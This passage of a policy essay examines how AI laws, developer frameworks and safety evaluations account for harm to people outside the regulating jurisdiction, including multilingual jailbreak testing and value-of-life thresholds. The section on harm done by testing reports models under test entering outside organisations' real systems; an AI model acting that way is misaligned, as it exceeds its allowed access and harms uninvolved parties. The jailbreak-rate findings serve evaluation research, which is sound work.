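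Both state laws still leave out some harms to foreigners. They exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity. If an American agency lawfully used a frontier model in an operation abroad, the developer would not have to count the people killed in that operation as part of a catastrophic risk. Neither law would have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, since eight deaths fall below the severity threshold and the attack was not a listed kind of incident.

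Foreign governments may not hear about a qualifying incident. California's law allows the state's emergency office and attorney general to pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but it does not mention foreign authorities. New York's office may pass them to "other governmental entities", which could include foreign ones. Both laws also require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering an imminent danger to life, and a foreign police force might qualify.

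### China and the Council of Europe

Like the European Union's rules, China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover imported services better than exported ones. Under Article 2, the measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to that public is exempt, so a Chinese developer that served only users abroad would have no duties under the measures. But regulators can act against foreign services offered in the mainland.

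The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Amnesty International (2024) had welcomed the draft as the first binding human rights instrument on AI, while pressing for effective enforcement. Article 16 requires each state that joins to adopt measures for identifying, assessing and preventing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The article sets no geographical limit, but the treaty builds on existing human rights law, under which it is often unclear what a state owes to people outside its territory. States also have more freedom in how they deal with private companies than with public bodies. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law.

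| Rule | Who must assess | Whose harm | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | The public, if the impact on the Union market is significant | At Union level |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Groups the system is likely to affect | No stated limit |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | The largest platforms and search engines | Users and the wider public | In the Union |
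| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Victims of a single incident above the severity threshold | No stated limit, but lawful federal activity is exempt |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers whose models have a link to New York | As in California | As in California |
| China's 2023 measures | Providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people | The state, the public and people whose rights the content infringes | Services to the public in mainland China |
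| Council of Europe convention | States that join, through measures for public bodies and companies | People whose human rights AI may affect | No stated limit, but national security is exempt and defence is outside |

### How the rules reach a company's own framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, was written to satisfy both California's rules and the European Union's. California's definition of the risks that developers must assess has no geographical limit, while the EU's is tied to the Union market. The framework uses the term "systemic risk" for both. Its definition covers severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of losses from a single incident, and, like California's, does not limit where the harm happens. A company that offers much the same model everywhere would gain little from estimating deaths in Europe separately from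 deaths elsewhere.

OpenAI's wording is narrower than California's SB 53 in one respect, because the statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths. An attack that blinded 500 people and killed nobody would qualify under SB 53 but would not meet OpenAI's figure for deaths. OpenAI may well treat such an attack as severe harm anyway, since it gives the figure only as an example.

The European rules widened the list of dangers that developers assess. OpenAI assesses harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes but California's definition leaves out. xAI's June 2026 framework covers the same four domains as OpenAI's. The European code thus seems to have led American companies to consider election interference wherever it happens, including in Kenya. It is less certain how thoroughly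 they consider it, since OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing before it.

OpenAI's framework assigns responsibility for compliance by jurisdiction. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying with California's law in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland for complying with the code in the European Union. The framework names no company that is responsible to people in Brazil or Kenya, for example. It may describe only part of what OpenAI does, since OpenAI (2026) calls its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says it goes beyond legal requirements. But people outside both jurisdictions have to rely on the company's own commitments for anything beyond what the law and the code require.

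### Data workers and the wider duty of care

AI can also harm people abroad before anyone uses it. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling passages of text, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder and torture. They worked for a contractor, Sama, and OpenAI used the labels to build a filter to protect ChatGPT's users. The four workers *Time* interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally.

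The European, American and Chinese laws in the table would not have made OpenAI assess this harm. The AI Act excludes most research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. SB 53 covers risks from a model's development only if they could lead to a catastrophic incident. Labellers often have little protection at home either. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that only 39 of 135 countries protected workers in their AI policies. In a foreword, the philanthropist Vilas Dhar describes a typical labeller, who is paid by the task while software tracks the work and a hidden system ranks the worker.

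The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, do cover these workers. Under the principles, every company should carry out human rights due diligence, which means continually finding, preventing and answering for its effects on people's rights. This includes harm that the company causes or contributes to, and harm directly linked to its products or services through its business relationships. Due diligence therefore covers a labeller whom a contractor employs in Nairobi and a Uyghur man whom a customer monitors with cameras in Xinjiang. The principles set no minimum number of victims. A company that can't deal with everything at once should start with the most severe harm, judged by how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right.

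The Guiding Principles have the best scope of any rules discussed here, but nobody can enforce them directly. In 2024 the European Union turned part of them into law with its corporate sustainability due diligence directive. The directive originally applied to European companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. A revision agreed in December 2025 raised these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, removed the Union-wide rules on civil liability and delayed compliance until 2029. Companies from outside the Union are covered if their turnover inside it exceeds €1.5 billion. A European developer with a few hundred staff is exempt regardless of how many people its models affect.

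The companies that remain under the directive must still look for human rights abuses in their own operations and among their suppliers, including indirect ones, so a large AI company would have to consider labellers abroad. The directive covers much less of what happens after a sale. It includes businesses that distribute, transport or store a product for the company, but not customers who use the product to hurt somebody. Most of the directive therefore doesn't cover people whom a foreign police force watches with a European system, and the AI Act has no export rules to protect them.

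### Whether legislatures can protect people abroad

Legislators can defend narrow scope clauses by saying they have no authority abroad. The European Parliament represents nobody in Nairobi and can't send inspectors there, and Kenya has its own parliament. On this view, writing "in the Union" into a law shows respect for other countries rather than indifference to them.

Limits on lawmakers' powers justify some of the exclusions. An American state has very little power to regulate the federal government, and the European Union's treaties leave national security to its member states, so California and the EU could not simply have extended their AI laws to armies and intelligence services. People abroad are unprotected because Congress and national parliaments, which could pass such laws, have not done so.

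The defence is much weaker for exports. A ban on exporting social scoring systems would restrict what a company in Lyon may sell from Lyon, and no inspector would need to go to Kenya. The AI Act already regulates Californian companies when people in Europe use their systems' output, which is a bolder use of power than regulating French companies. States have also regulated their own companies to protect people abroad. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to plan how to prevent serious human rights abuses by their subsidiaries and suppliers, including those in other countries. The Union bans exports of gallows and electric chairs under its power over trade, and it could use that power for AI systems too if its power over the internal market were not enough.

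It is disputed whether states must regulate the harm their companies do abroad. Amnesty International argues that international law obliges the European Union and its member states to stop their companies from profiting from human rights abuses by exporting surveillance technology. According to the official commentary on the UN Guiding Principles, human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad, but does not generally forbid it either, provided there is a recognised basis for jurisdiction, such as the company being based in that state. Amnesty may be overstating the duty, but legislators who say they lack the authority to regulate are wrong if the law permits it.

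A better objection is that foreign voters may want what Europeans have banned. If another democracy allows live facial recognition in its streets, a European export ban partly overrides that choice. That is a reason to be cautious about bans but not about assessments, because a developer can count harm to Kenyans without deciding anything for Kenya. The objection also depends on the buyer representing the people at risk. Uyghurs had no say when the Chinese authorities bought the surveillance systems used on them.

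Leaving each country to protect its own residents also works only if every country can do so, which is the condition Goodin set for putting compatriots first. Adams and colleagues found that where countries in the Global South had an active framework for an area of AI policy, it was binding in 22% of cases, compared with 58% in the North. Dhar blames a lack of bargaining power rather than skill, since these governments must regulate technologies they depend on and cannot yet replace. If that is right, Kenya's parliament has full authority over a model that harms Kenyans but little leverage over the American company that made it. California's legislature has that leverage, and SB 53 already covers Kenyan deaths above a minimum number.

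## Which languages, places and threats are tested

California's SB 53 counts 60 patients in Nairobi the same as 60 in Los Angeles, but that helps the patients in Nairobi only if the developer's tests reveal that a model could kill them. Whether the tests reveal this is represented in the counting model by the detection term q.

A typical evaluation before release has five steps. The testers choose which threats to look for, write prompts that might draw out a harmful answer, and decide which languages to use. People or another AI model then grade the answers, and the developer compares the failure rate with a pass mark. Each step can miss some foreign harm, and the losses compound. If every step keeps 80% of the foreign harm that reaches it, about a third is left at the end (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In the earlier example, the assessor wrongly approved the system after counting less than two thirds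 of the foreign harm. Two such steps would be enough to cause that mistake, because together they would keep only 64%.

### Choosing threats and writing prompts

In 2025, AI institutes from eight countries and the European Union, led by Singapore, tested two models together to learn how to run safety tests across languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). They used Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which anyone can download. They tested whether the models would help with violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy violations or breaches of intellectual property, and whether they could be jailbroken, meaning tricked into ignoring their safety instructions. The institutes took prompts from existing collections and produced more than 6,000 new translations of them.

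Those five would worry people almost anywhere, but other harms depend on the place. Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues are building a database of AI risks for India. Their paper, *ASTRA* (2026), points out that Western lists of AI risks omit caste bias. Many Indians also use initials to hide their caste, and Western frameworks tend to miss this privacy concern because they focus on identifying individuals. But the Indian database includes only harms that a new version of the system could prevent, so it leaves out harms from weapons that work as intended.

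IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an exercise that the Singapore government agency ran with partners in nine Asian countries in late 2024. Before anyone tested a model, experts from each country picked the biases that mattered most there. The Indian experts added caste to the usual categories, and the South Korean experts added physical appearance.

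A translated prompt can fail to test for the risks that matter locally. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West. A health test written in English and translated into an Indian language may leave it out. In the institutes' joint exercise, Canada's team found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright infringement under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016.

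### Results by language

The joint exercise covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. On average, human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Most other languages scored slightly below English, and all came within about 10 to 15% of it. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, with only about half the answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model.

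English did not always score highest. On privacy, its acceptability rate was about 8% below that of the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other. The two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, so protection in a small language isn't necessarily weak. The gap suggests that developers' choices matter as well as the amount of Kiswahili text available. Both models were old by 2026, the institutes ran most tests only once, and newer models may do better.

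The Singapore exercise found a larger difference between languages, but its figures are harder to interpret. In a half-day challenge, 54 experts questioned four models (SEA-LION, Claude 3.5, Aya and Llama 3.1) as ordinary users would, without trying to attack them. Graders accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 answers that the experts had flagged as biased, and 69.4% of the accepted cases were in regional languages rather than English. In 86.1% of cases, a single prompt was enough to produce the biased answer. Both percentages are shares of the failures found, not of the prompts tried, and IMDA acknowledges that the experts' command of each language affected the split. An online round with 308 participants produced another 1,887 accepted cases. A follow-up with over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested for leaks of private data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*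 (2026).

A smaller test gives a cleaner comparison, because it used the same requests in every language. Madhava Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, took harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English collection, and had software translate them into five languages. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, reports how often a small version of Llama 3.1 gave an unsafe answer:

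| Language | Unsafe answers to 75 requests | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% |
| Tagalog | 5 | 6.7% |
| Hindi | 7 | 9.3% |
| Yoruba | 7 | 9.3% |
| Bengali | 8 | 10.7% |
| Swahili | 8 | 10.7% |

Another model graded the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. Gaikwad's significance test also counts five translations of one request as five separate requests, which overstates the strength of the evidence. Still, even for Swahili alone, eight failures against none would be unlikely to happen by chance. Gaikwad contrasts these rates with the 79% that other researchers measured on GPT-4 in 2023, and takes the drop as a sign that developers have addressed many of the earlier failures. That is plausible, though the two tests used different models and methods.

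Gaikwad left out a set of requests about copyright because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba. Similarly, some Telugu answers in the joint exercise were gibberish. A model that cannot write in a language does little harm in it, but this protection disappears as the model improves. A good safety result from an early version may therefore be weak evidence about the safety of a later one.

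The language of a test is also a poor guide to who is in danger. An attacker can write in any language, so a weak safeguard in Swahili may lead to a cyberattack on Ohio. Even a developer that cared only about Americans would therefore have a reason to fix that safeguard. It would have much less reason to fix bad medical advice or ethnic stereotypes in Swahili, since those mostly hurt people who use the language or live among people who do.

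### Graders and pass marks

Human graders are expensive, so testers often have another model do the grading. Vij and colleagues found that human and model graders disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. They disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information, which the model grader often marked as acceptable.

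Kiswahili was not among the languages with large disagreements in that exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated grading was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in a later joint exercise, which tested AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools. A grader that works in one kind of test may therefore fail in another, and only people who know the language are likely to notice.

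Human graders have to decide whose rules apply. Canada's team based its Cantonese prompts on Hong Kong's dialect and culture but judged the answers by the law and circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Other groups of Cantonese speakers might have judged some answers differently. Most languages also had few graders, so one person's view of a borderline answer could strongly affect the results.

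Averaging results across languages can hide correctly recorded failures. If a developer applied xAI's 2025 limit of fewer than one failure in twenty to each language in Gaikwad's results, the model would pass in English and fail in the other five. If the developer instead took an average weighted by language use, with 90% of the weight on English and 10% shared among the rest, the overall failure rate would be about 0.9% and the model would pass. A separate pass mark for each language would prevent this, but measuring each rate reliably would take more prompts per language.

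### Harms missing from the list

Gaikwad accepts that automated attackers found more weaknesses than human testers in recent contests, and at lower cost, but rejects some researchers' conclusion that they can replace human testers. In these contests, people and machines both search for harms on a list written in advance, which reflects its writers' language, laws and institutions. An automated attacker can search the list more thoroughly than a person can, but this does not add missing harms to it. Gaikwad argues that a tester usually has to know a place where a harm occurs to notice that the list omits it.

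Gaikwad draws support from cryptography and medicine. Cryptographers spent about two decades proving that the mathematics of their codes was secure. But when Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993, he found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementation and human procedures. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could have children out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, so doctors learned about doses and side effects from mostly male patients. Manufacturers likewise calibrated devices that measure blood oxygen mostly on people with light skin, and the devices showed dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

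These cases show that a sound test of the wrong population can mislead people for decades. They do not prove that AI testing has the same problem, and Gaikwad names three findings that would count against the argument:

- An automated attacker restricted to an English-centred list finds harms specific to non-Western places as often as local testers do.
- The harms that English tests miss turn out to be spread at random across languages and countries.
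- Reports of harm in other languages reach developers, and lead to fixes, as quickly as reports in English.

Gaikwad's own experiment bears on the second point, since the failures appeared in every language except English. It does not test the central claim, because every request came from the English list, so the harmful answers were of kinds the list already included. Failing in other languages is a real weakness, but a developer could fix it by translating the list, without asking anyone in Lagos what else it should include.

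The work in India and Singapore is better evidence for the central claim, because local experts named biases that the standard lists lacked. But the claim may apply more to fixed lists than to automation. A strong language model's training data includes a great deal about caste, so the model could suggest caste if someone asked what an Indian list should contain. It might be much worse at predicting how caste shows up in a particular lending app, because few people have written about that. Testers could test this by having a model and a group of local experts each extend the same list, then comparing which additions revealed real failures.

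### Which harms reach the news

A developer that misses a harm before release can still learn about it afterwards and correct the model. Much of the public record of such harms is in incident databases, whose editors collect reports of AI failures, largely from the news. Gaikwad argues that most of this news is in English, so the databases over-represent harms in English-speaking countries and under-represent harms to remote or marginalised groups. Correcting models more often would not help people whose injuries are never recorded.

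News coverage of AI harms also differs by region. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About half covered harm to society, such as job losses and political deception, while 7% covered threats to human existence. Of all regions, Africa had the highest share of articles on societal harm, at 55.6%, and the lowest share on existential threats. Unsafe content, which includes sexual images made without consent, featured in 15.6% of articles from the Middle East but 6.2% of those from Asia.

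The same researchers compared six countries more closely in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). Socioeconomic or environmental harm featured in 44.6% of the South African articles, compared with 37.3% in the United States, 28.9% in India and 25.1% in Israel. Malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, featured in 38.6% of Australian articles and 31.1% of American ones. A developer that relied on American news would therefore set somewhat different priorities from one that used South African news.

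These figures measure what editors published, which may differ widely from how often each harm occurred. Both studies covered only articles in English, so they cannot show what Hindi or Arabic newspapers reported, or how much an English-only database misses. The smaller differences between regions deserve little weight, because a language model sorted the articles in both studies. In the 27-country study, the model agreed only moderately with the human coders, so the researchers dropped six of their twelve categories.

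It is nevertheless fairly clear that the bias is toward missing harms reported in languages other than English. If only a local-language paper reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice in Kiswahili, an editor who reads only English may never find the story. Facebook had a related problem when it had too few Burmese-speaking moderators.

### Who sets the institutes' agendas

Governments could make up for what developers and editors miss, but few countries belong to the network behind the joint exercises. Adan and colleagues count ten member institutes, from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya's is the only one in Africa, and Latin America has none. The exercises included Hindi and Telugu, although India was not a member.

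Members of the network do not necessarily control its tests. Adan and colleagues examined the network's three published exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya graded Kiswahili answers in the multilingual exercise. In the later exercise on agents, it wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Canada had no recorded role in running models either, so lack of money cannot fully explain the pattern. The documents do not show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run models.

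Critics object more to which risks the institutes test for. Liz Orembo, of the policy institute Research ICT Africa, distinguishes between risks that arise from a model's capabilities and risks that arise where people use it. Orembo argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that the institutes concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, deception and loss of control. Meanwhile, credit-scoring systems shut informal workers out of loans, and automated welfare systems offer no way to appeal. A model that passes every test for catastrophic risk can still cause these harms.

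In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in ten years, although researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Both work for Eticas, which carries out such audits, so they have an interest in governments and funders paying for more of them. That is a reason to check their count, but their interest doesn't account for a gap this large.

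Their best example is an audit that the institutions behind it never published. A Latin American government used a model to score 3.9 million children by risk, so that local offices could decide whom to help first. The model predicted whether the state would separate a child from their family, which happened to about 3 in 1,000 children. Its headline accuracy score was 0.94 out of 1, but at the level that triggered alerts, it missed roughly one in four of the children whom the state did separate. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data.

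The reply to these critics is that catastrophic risks fall on Africans and Latin Americans too. A pandemic started with a model's help would not stay in the country that built the model, and it might kill more people where hospitals have fewer beds. Orembo accepts these dangers as legitimate concerns. There is also a practical case for putting them first. A frontier developer can correct a dangerous model for everyone before release. People in Nairobi cannot correct it themselves, whereas a government can, at least in principle, inspect its own welfare system.

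Both sides are right about different systems. The child-scoring model belonged to a national ministry and judged that country's own children, so this was not foreign harm in the ordinary sense. An institute in London would have had no authority to inspect it, and would not have gained any by testing fewer biological threats. Galdon Clavell and Magaard instead want the development banks and charities that fund many of these systems to insist on independent audits. An international institution paid for the child-scoring system and prompted its audit, which shows that funders have this power, but also that an audit does the public little good if nobody has to release it.

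The critics have a stronger case when a foreign general-purpose model causes the harm directly. Orembo reports that a UN scientific panel found machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. A doctor or patient cannot easily detect such a mistake, and the developer could have looked for it before release. A test for such mistakes would assess both the model's abilities and a danger to people who already depend on it.

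The institutes' joint exercises also covered privacy and fraud, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard go too far when they describe the institutes as designed to monitor only frontier models and dangers such as biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and election interference. But they are right that the institutes have no mandate to follow a system once people are using it. The institutes' budgets average about $10 million, so an institute that took on this work would have to drop something else or find more money. Orembo proposes that African countries share an institute through the African Union, since few of them could afford their own.

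### What developers promised in New Delhi

The case for testing in more languages made some progress at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit series began in Britain in 2023 with a focus on existential risk, but by New Delhi it had turned to AI's effects in the real world (Singh, Ranjan and colleagues, *For People, Planet, and Progress*, 2026). The Indian government announced voluntary commitments at the summit (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Both global frontier developers and Indian ones such as Sarvam and BharatGen joined them (IANS, *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*).

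Under the first of two commitments, companies would share anonymous, aggregated information about how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and productivity. The second was to strengthen testing across languages and local contexts. Bhatia and colleagues call the testing commitment the first of its kind and a massive step forward, but warn that it could become a box-ticking exercise.

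Their worry is reasonable, because companies can technically meet the second commitment with the tests they already have. Of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, many with millions of speakers appear in only one existing test. A company could translate an English test into a few widely spoken languages, pass it and say it had met the commitment. Since the commitment is voluntary, a company that did less would face no penalty.

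Outsiders can judge whether a developer has kept its promise only if they know its results for each language, including the bad ones, who wrote the prompts, and what the company changed in response. Unless companies publish this information, a promise to test in Kiswahili gives Kenyans little more than they had before the summit. Bhatia and colleagues ask companies to publish detailed results regularly and to tell the communities they consult what they have improved. They also want evaluators who are independent of the developer, since companies that grant access to researchers can choose whom to admit.

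### Harm done by testing

Tests can also harm people directly. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models under test had entered the real systems of outside organisations. Such an organisation is not a user of the model, and the harm reaches it before the model is released. An assessment that covers only what a model might do after release leaves out this harm, however carefully the testers grade the model's answers.

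Since the AI Act exempts most such testing and California's reporting rules do not mention foreign authorities, an organisation harmed abroad may depend on the developer to identify it, work out what the model did and tell it. Developers could assess each risky test separately, limit what the model can reach and plan how to warn outsiders in any country. This would slow some tests, but it would protect people who have no say in whether the tests take place.

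## Putting numbers on deaths and losses abroad

Once a developer or a ministry has found a danger to people abroad, it must judge how serious it is. Many developers and legislators use a severity threshold, a number of deaths or a sum of money above which they treat a harm as severe or catastrophic. Government economists often put a price on every expected death. Either method can lower the weight w in the counting model, even if nobody thinks that foreigners matter less.

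### Where developers draw the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it relies on other safeguards for smaller harms. The framework it published for regulators in May 2026 sets much lower thresholds of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from one incident. OpenAI acknowledges that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion, the older threshold is 40 times as high for deaths and 200 times as high for losses.

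OpenAI also reserves its closest tracking for dangers whose harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied. Whether a harm can be remedied depends on where it happens. A country with vaccine factories and spare hospital beds might contain an outbreak that a country without them could not, and OpenAI does not specify which country's capacity its staff should assume.

The lower figures come from California. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of the state's law set the threshold at 100 people and counted damage to "rights in money or property". The final law, *California SB 53* (2025), lowered the threshold to 50 people and counted only damage to or loss of property. In August 2025, xAI (2025) focused on attacks that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. By December it had adopted California's definition. Its June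 2026 framework gives no figure, although it still refers to "significance and severity thresholds".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deliberately leaves out numbers. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and deals with legal thresholds in separate documents. Its one benchmark is for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where the concern is events at least as bad as COVID-19. A pandemic on that scale would reach almost every country, so this benchmark covers foreigners well. But a disaster that ruined one small country might not destabilise any global system, and could fall outside the definition even if it killed tens of thousands of people.

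Anthropic also aims to ensure that its models' benefits exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". In principle, this requires a global total, but the policy gives no method for adding a gain in one country to a death in another. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes severe harm from merely significant harm but gives no number for either, and it says that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. Definitions like these avoid setting a bad number, but they leave outsiders unable to tell whether 60 deaths in Nairobi would count.

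A threshold that combines deaths and money implies an exchange rate between them. California's 50 people and $1 billion work out at $20 million per person. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a scale whose top level, catastrophic, begins at one million deaths or $100 billion of losses, or only $100,000 per death.

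| Source | People | Money | Dollars per person at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million, on the lowest reading of both figures |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion of property | $20 million |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion of property damage or losses | $20 million |
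| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 killed | Over $1 billion | $10 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million killed | Over $100 billion | $100,000 |

A financial loss alone can easily reach the threshold for catastrophe, although nobody proposes to trade lives for money at these rates. In the survey, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe within five years if organisations added no new safeguards. Some may have been imagining a million deaths, and others a $100 billion loss that killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on whatever was easiest to quantify.

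### A billion dollars in a rich and a poor economy

A toll of fifty deaths means the same in any country, but a billion dollars is a much larger share of some economies than of others. Suppose a cyberattack costs a country 2% of its national income. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one, the loss is $600 billion, which exceeds every monetary threshold in the table. In a $15 billion economy, the same 2% is $300 million, which exceeds none of them.

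A $1 billion loss is about 18 minutes of output in the larger economy and 24 days of output in the smaller one. An attack on the smaller economy would have to destroy more than 13 years of output to reach $200 billion in losses.

The death threshold therefore provides most of the protection for people in poor countries, and California helped them more by halving it than it would have by halving the monetary threshold. A severe enough economic loss will also kill people who can no longer afford food or medicine, but an assessor might struggle to attribute those deaths to a single incident and may not try.

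SB 53's focus on property widens the gap. If an attack shut down a mobile payment network for a month, street traders could lose most of their income without losing any property. OpenAI's phrase "property damages or losses" might cover that lost income, depending on how its staff read it.

As with the hospitals in Nairobi and Munich, a model that could do this damage in a poor country could often do far more in a rich one, enough to cross the threshold there. The exception is when the damage depends on a weakness found only in the poor country, such as a flaw in a payment system that no rich country uses.

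### The value of a statistical life

Economists who compare deaths with money usually start from the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay to reduce small risks. *The Use of Average Damages*, part of an assessment by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), gives an example in which each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to cut their risk of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $1 million for a measure that saves one life on average, so the value of a statistical life in that community is $1 million. The figure describes what people will pay for a little more safety, and using it doesn't require believing that a particular person is worth that much.

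People with less money can pay less, so the value falls with income. Analysts who lack data for a country often estimate it from another country's value:

V = V_ref × (y / y_ref)^ε

Here V_ref is the value in the reference country, y and y_ref are average incomes in the two countries, and ε is the income elasticity, which determines how steeply the value changes with income. For example, the reference country might have an average income of $60,000 and a value of $10 million per life, somewhat less than the roughly $13 million that the US Department of Transportation has used in recent years. The other country might have an average income of $1,500, one fortieth as much. If ε is 1, the value of a life there is also one fortieth, or $250,000. If ε is 0.5, it is about $1.6 million, and if ε is 1.5, about $40,000. Choosing 1.5 instead of 0.5 therefore lowers the value of a life by a factor of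 40, though few readers would notice such a technical choice.

The lower figure is appropriate when a health ministry in the poorer country decides how to spend its own budget. The ministry cannot spend $10 million on every life it might save, because it would run out of money after saving very few people. A value based on local incomes helps it spend on what its residents need most.

It makes much less sense for a foreign government that is creating the danger. In the earlier example, a government's factory will kill five people downstream unless the government buys a $10 million filter. At $10 million per life the filter is worth $50 million, but at $250,000 per life it is worth only $1.25 million, so the government will not buy it. The government would then be using its victims' poverty as a reason to let them die for its residents' benefit. Asking what the victims would pay to avoid the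 risk also treats the factory owner as entitled to impose it. An analyst could instead ask how much money the victims would accept to bear the risk, an amount their incomes do not limit.

### The 1995 dispute over climate deaths

These values caused an international row in 1995, when the IPCC was preparing its second assessment of climate change. A team of economists including David Pearce of University College London had estimated the social costs of warming. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that the team valued lives at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones. The Independent noted that most of the deaths would occur in developing countries, where the lower value applied.

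The low values mattered because the estimated total damage was close to the cost of cutting emissions. The economists put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2% of the world economy, and some estimates of that cost were higher. Aubrey Meyer, a campaigner at the Global Commons Institute in London, said governments would have concluded that doing little was cheaper. David Pearce denied that the work was an argument for inaction.

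India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, had already written to other governments before a climate conference in Berlin that spring. In the letter, which the Global Commons Institute reproduced, Nath called the cost-benefit procedures "absurd and discriminatory". At a meeting in Geneva in July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of the chapter and asked for the same value for every life, preferably the higher one. Down To Earth named R. K. Pachauri, of an Indian research institute, among the economists, so the dispute was not simply between rich countries' economists and poor countries.

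David Pearce refused to revise the chapter and called the argument one of "scientific correctness versus political correctness". His main defence was that the report recorded how people with different incomes value risk. He told Times Higher Education that valuing everyone equally would mean "allocating all our national income to life-saving". But the delegates were asking how to value harm that came largely from rich countries' emissions. They were not asking every country to spend as though its residents earned $60,000, which would be a real problem.

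Reports conflicted on how much the values affected the result. David Pearce told Fred Pearce that averaging them would not change the overall conclusions much. According to Times Higher Education, the summary acknowledged that the economists would have drawn the opposite conclusion if they had valued all lives equally. Both could be true, because there are two ways to equalise the values. Suppose warming kills 10,000 people in rich countries and 90,000 in poor ones, and a fifth of the world's population is rich. The original values give a loss of $24 billion. Valuing every life at the population average of $380,000 raises the loss to $38 billion, while using the rich countries' value for everyone raises it to $150 billion.

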